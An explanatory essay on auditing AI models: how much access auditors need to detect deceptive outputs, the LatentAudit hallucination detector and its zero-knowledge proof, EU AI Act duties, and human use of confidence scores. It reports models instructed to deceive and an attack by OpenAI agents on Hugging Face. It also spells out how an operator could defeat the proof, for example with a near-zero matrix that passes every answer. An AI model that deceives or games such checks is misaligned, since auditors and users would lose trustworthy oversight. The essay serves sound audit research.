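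*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. Querying a system tests how it actually behaves, works for any type of model and exposes fewer secrets. The paper leaves open which audits need more access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied that question experimentally in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

One task was to detect when four open language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, had followed an instruction to deceive. A classifier without access to hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.90 after training on 3,000 transcripts. A classifier with access to the hidden state closest to the output reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and full access was hardly better than access to one layer.

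The advantage depended on familiar data. With full access and the most training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on new types of lies, and for one type, more access made the result worse. Deliberate lies also differ from hallucinations because a model that lies could have given the right answer. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a hallucination probe would work.

In a task closer to checking an operator's records, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who reports a model's response to one input as its response to another. They used small classifiers with five input features instead of language models. An auditor who saw only the reported verdict did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50. Adding the raw score and all three hidden layers raised the average AUROC by about 0.19. Internal states can therefore help expose a false record, unless the developer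 fakes those too.

In practice, developers decide how much outsiders see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to model internals as highly limited. Goyal and colleagues cite the outside investigation of OpenAI agents' 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

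### LatentAudit's score

A cryptographic proof might let outsiders check a calculation without seeing the private data behind it. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, combine such a proof with a white-box detector for answers based on retrieved documents. The detector works as follows:

1. Select the eight most distinctive words or word pieces in the answer, favouring those that are rare in a set of calibration examples.
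2. Average their hidden states at a layer near the middle of the model. This gives the answer vector, a.
3. Convert the retrieved text into a vector with a separate embedding model, and use a fitted matrix to give it the same length as a. This gives the evidence vector, e.
4. Compute the Mahalanobis distance between the two vectors.
5. Flag the answer if the distance exceeds a threshold chosen on the calibration examples.

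The distance is

D = √[(a − e)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − e)]

where Σ is a covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together in the calibration examples. The formula gives more weight to differences in directions that normally vary little. For example, suppose two unrelated directions have variances of 9 and 0.25, and the vectors differ by 3 in the first and 1 in the second. The squared distance is 9/9 + 1/0.25 = 5, so D is about 2.24. The smaller difference contributes four times as much as the larger one.

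The main test sets contain 2,000 examples from each of PubMedQA, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two documents. Half of the examples are faithful. To create the others, Yu and colleagues replaced the retrieved text with text that contradicts the answer. They used 10% of each set for calibration. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on PubMedQA:

| Detector | AUROC | Time per answer |
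|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.948 | 5.3 seconds |
| LatentAudit | 0.942 | 0.77 milliseconds |
| INSIDE | 0.908 | 3.8 milliseconds |
| SAPLMA | 0.882 | 1.5 milliseconds |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.871 | 28.5 seconds |
| Perplexity | 0.722 | Almost none |

Across five models and three question sets, LatentAudit scored between 0.905 and 0.948. Its speed is impressive, but the AUROC and F1 reported for GPT-4o, the judge it was compared with, can't both describe the same verdicts. GPT-4o gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and on a balanced set, an AUROC of 0.948 from such verdicts implies an F1 of at least 0.945, but the reported F1 is 0.881. The comparison also leaves out a small entailment model, the obvious inexpensive alternative.

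LatentAudit's accuracy depends on the matrix Yu and colleagues fitted in step 3. Without it, the AUROC fell from 0.942 to 0.648. They fitted the matrix on 200 examples, and it probably has over 1.5 million entries. LatentAudit therefore learns from data much as a probe does, although they describe it as requiring no training.

### Missing and partial evidence

Yu and colleagues also built a harder test from 400 faithful examples in each of two question sets. Each example appears in four versions: faithful, contradicted, with evidence on a similar topic from the wrong source (a retrieval miss), and with only part of the necessary evidence. For HotpotQA, partial support meant removing one of the two documents. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models for separating each type of error from faithful answers:

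| Type of error | PubMedQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.994–0.998 | 0.986–0.993 |
| Retrieval miss | 0.954–0.971 | 0.965–0.976 |
| Partial support | 0.922–0.976 | 0.821–0.855 |

Partial support is difficult because the remaining evidence still resembles the answer. In one example, the answer was that a therapy reduces mortality, but the evidence was only that researchers had evaluated it in 100 patients. The distance was 5.9, above the threshold of about 5.4, so LatentAudit rejected the answer. The study counts this as a false alarm, but the rejection is correct by the study's own definition, since the evidence doesn't support the answer.

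On PubMedQA, Llama-3-8B's overall AUROC was higher on this harder test (0.982) than on the main one (0.942). Contradictions alone scored 0.998 on the harder test, although the main test consists entirely of contradictions. How the examples are constructed therefore affects the score considerably. Yu and colleagues also describe contradictions in one place as changed evidence and in another as answers with a swapped name. Changed evidence directly alters the vector e, so LatentAudit may be detecting the mismatched text more than any sign of error in the model. Tests on errors that models make when given the correct documents would settle this.

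Parameters from one question set worked fairly well on the other. Using PubMedQA's parameters on HotpotQA lowered the AUROC from 0.928 to 0.916, and using HotpotQA's parameters on PubMedQA lowered it from 0.942 to 0.902.

### What the proof establishes

LatentAudit can attach a zero-knowledge proof, a short cryptographic message showing that a calculation gave the stated result without revealing its private inputs. The public inputs are the threshold, an audit number and a hash of the generated text (a short code that changes if the text changes). The answer vector, the evidence vector and the inverse covariance matrix stay private. Software rounds these values to a fixed precision, calculates the squared distance between the two vectors and checks that it doesn't exceed the squared threshold. A program on a blockchain can then verify the proof.

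Yu and colleagues report that this rounding preserves 99.8% of the AUROC and that a proof takes about 12 milliseconds. The calculation involves about 17 million multiplications for vectors of 4,096 numbers, so 12 milliseconds seems very short and needs independent confirmation. The cost is also unclear, because the main text gives $0.0017 per answer on Arbitrum, a low-cost blockchain network, while an appendix gives $1.09 for verification on the same network.

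Even a valid proof covers only the distance test. It leaves several other things unproved:

- **The model run.** The proof doesn't include the calculation that produced the answer vector, so an operator could submit a vector from another answer. The hash identifies the text, but nothing in the described calculation links that text to the vector.
- **The evidence.** An operator could submit a vector for a document that the model never received.
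- **The matrix.** An operator could replace the private matrix with one whose entries are all close to zero. Every distance would then be close to zero, and every answer would pass with a valid proof.
- **The quality of the detector.** A correctly computed score can still miss errors, and an answer can be faithful to a false document. Yu and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

The operator could fix the matrix problem by publishing a hash of the approved matrix and checking each proof against it. This would also reveal any later change to the matrix. Verifying the model run is much harder. Yu and colleagues consider real-time proofs impractical for a complete model with billions of parameters. An auditor with access to the weights could instead rerun a random sample of answers. Neither measure would help a customer understand or contest a distance of 5.9.

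### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen applicants or lenders use to assess creditworthiness. A text generator doesn't become high-risk merely because it can hallucinate. Three articles bear directly on reliability scores:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months.
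- Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, and the instructions must declare that level and the metrics behind it.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the standalone systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products under Annex I (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish technical standards, and systems that follow those standards will be presumed compliant.

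None of the three articles requires a particular type of hallucination detector. The transparency requirement slightly favours readable scores, because a deployer can interpret "three of five answers agreed" more easily than a position in a model's hidden states. A calibrated probe with clear instructions could still meet that requirement. The accuracy requirement could favour whichever detector catches more errors in the intended use.

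The logging requirement doesn't specifically require sampled answers or hidden states to be kept, so a company could record a score without enough data for anyone to recompute it. Regulators can request a high-risk system's source code under Article 74, but only when they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to an explanation of the system's role. An unsupported claim shown beside its source would be more useful in such an explanation than a probe's score.

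### Whether showing a score improves decisions

A score that passes all four tests may still not help the person who reads it. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict whether someone's income exceeded a certain amount, with advice from a model. Showing the model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the model lacks, so that they can find a better answer when they doubt its advice.

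The type of signal matters too. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers code written by a language model. Highlighting the tokens with the lowest probabilities was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the tokens that a separate model predicted programmers were most likely to edit led to faster work and more targeted changes, although this signal was less readable than the probabilities.

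An AI tool can also warn users by expressing uncertainty in words. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 404 people who answered medical questions with an AI search tool. First-person expressions of uncertainty made participants less likely to agree with the tool and more accurate overall. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

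None of these experiments compared a disagreement score with a hidden-state probe. A direct test would give reviewers the same answers along with either a number alone, the conflicting samples, the relevant source passage or highlights from a probe. It would then measure how many errors they corrected, how many correct statements they changed and how long they took.
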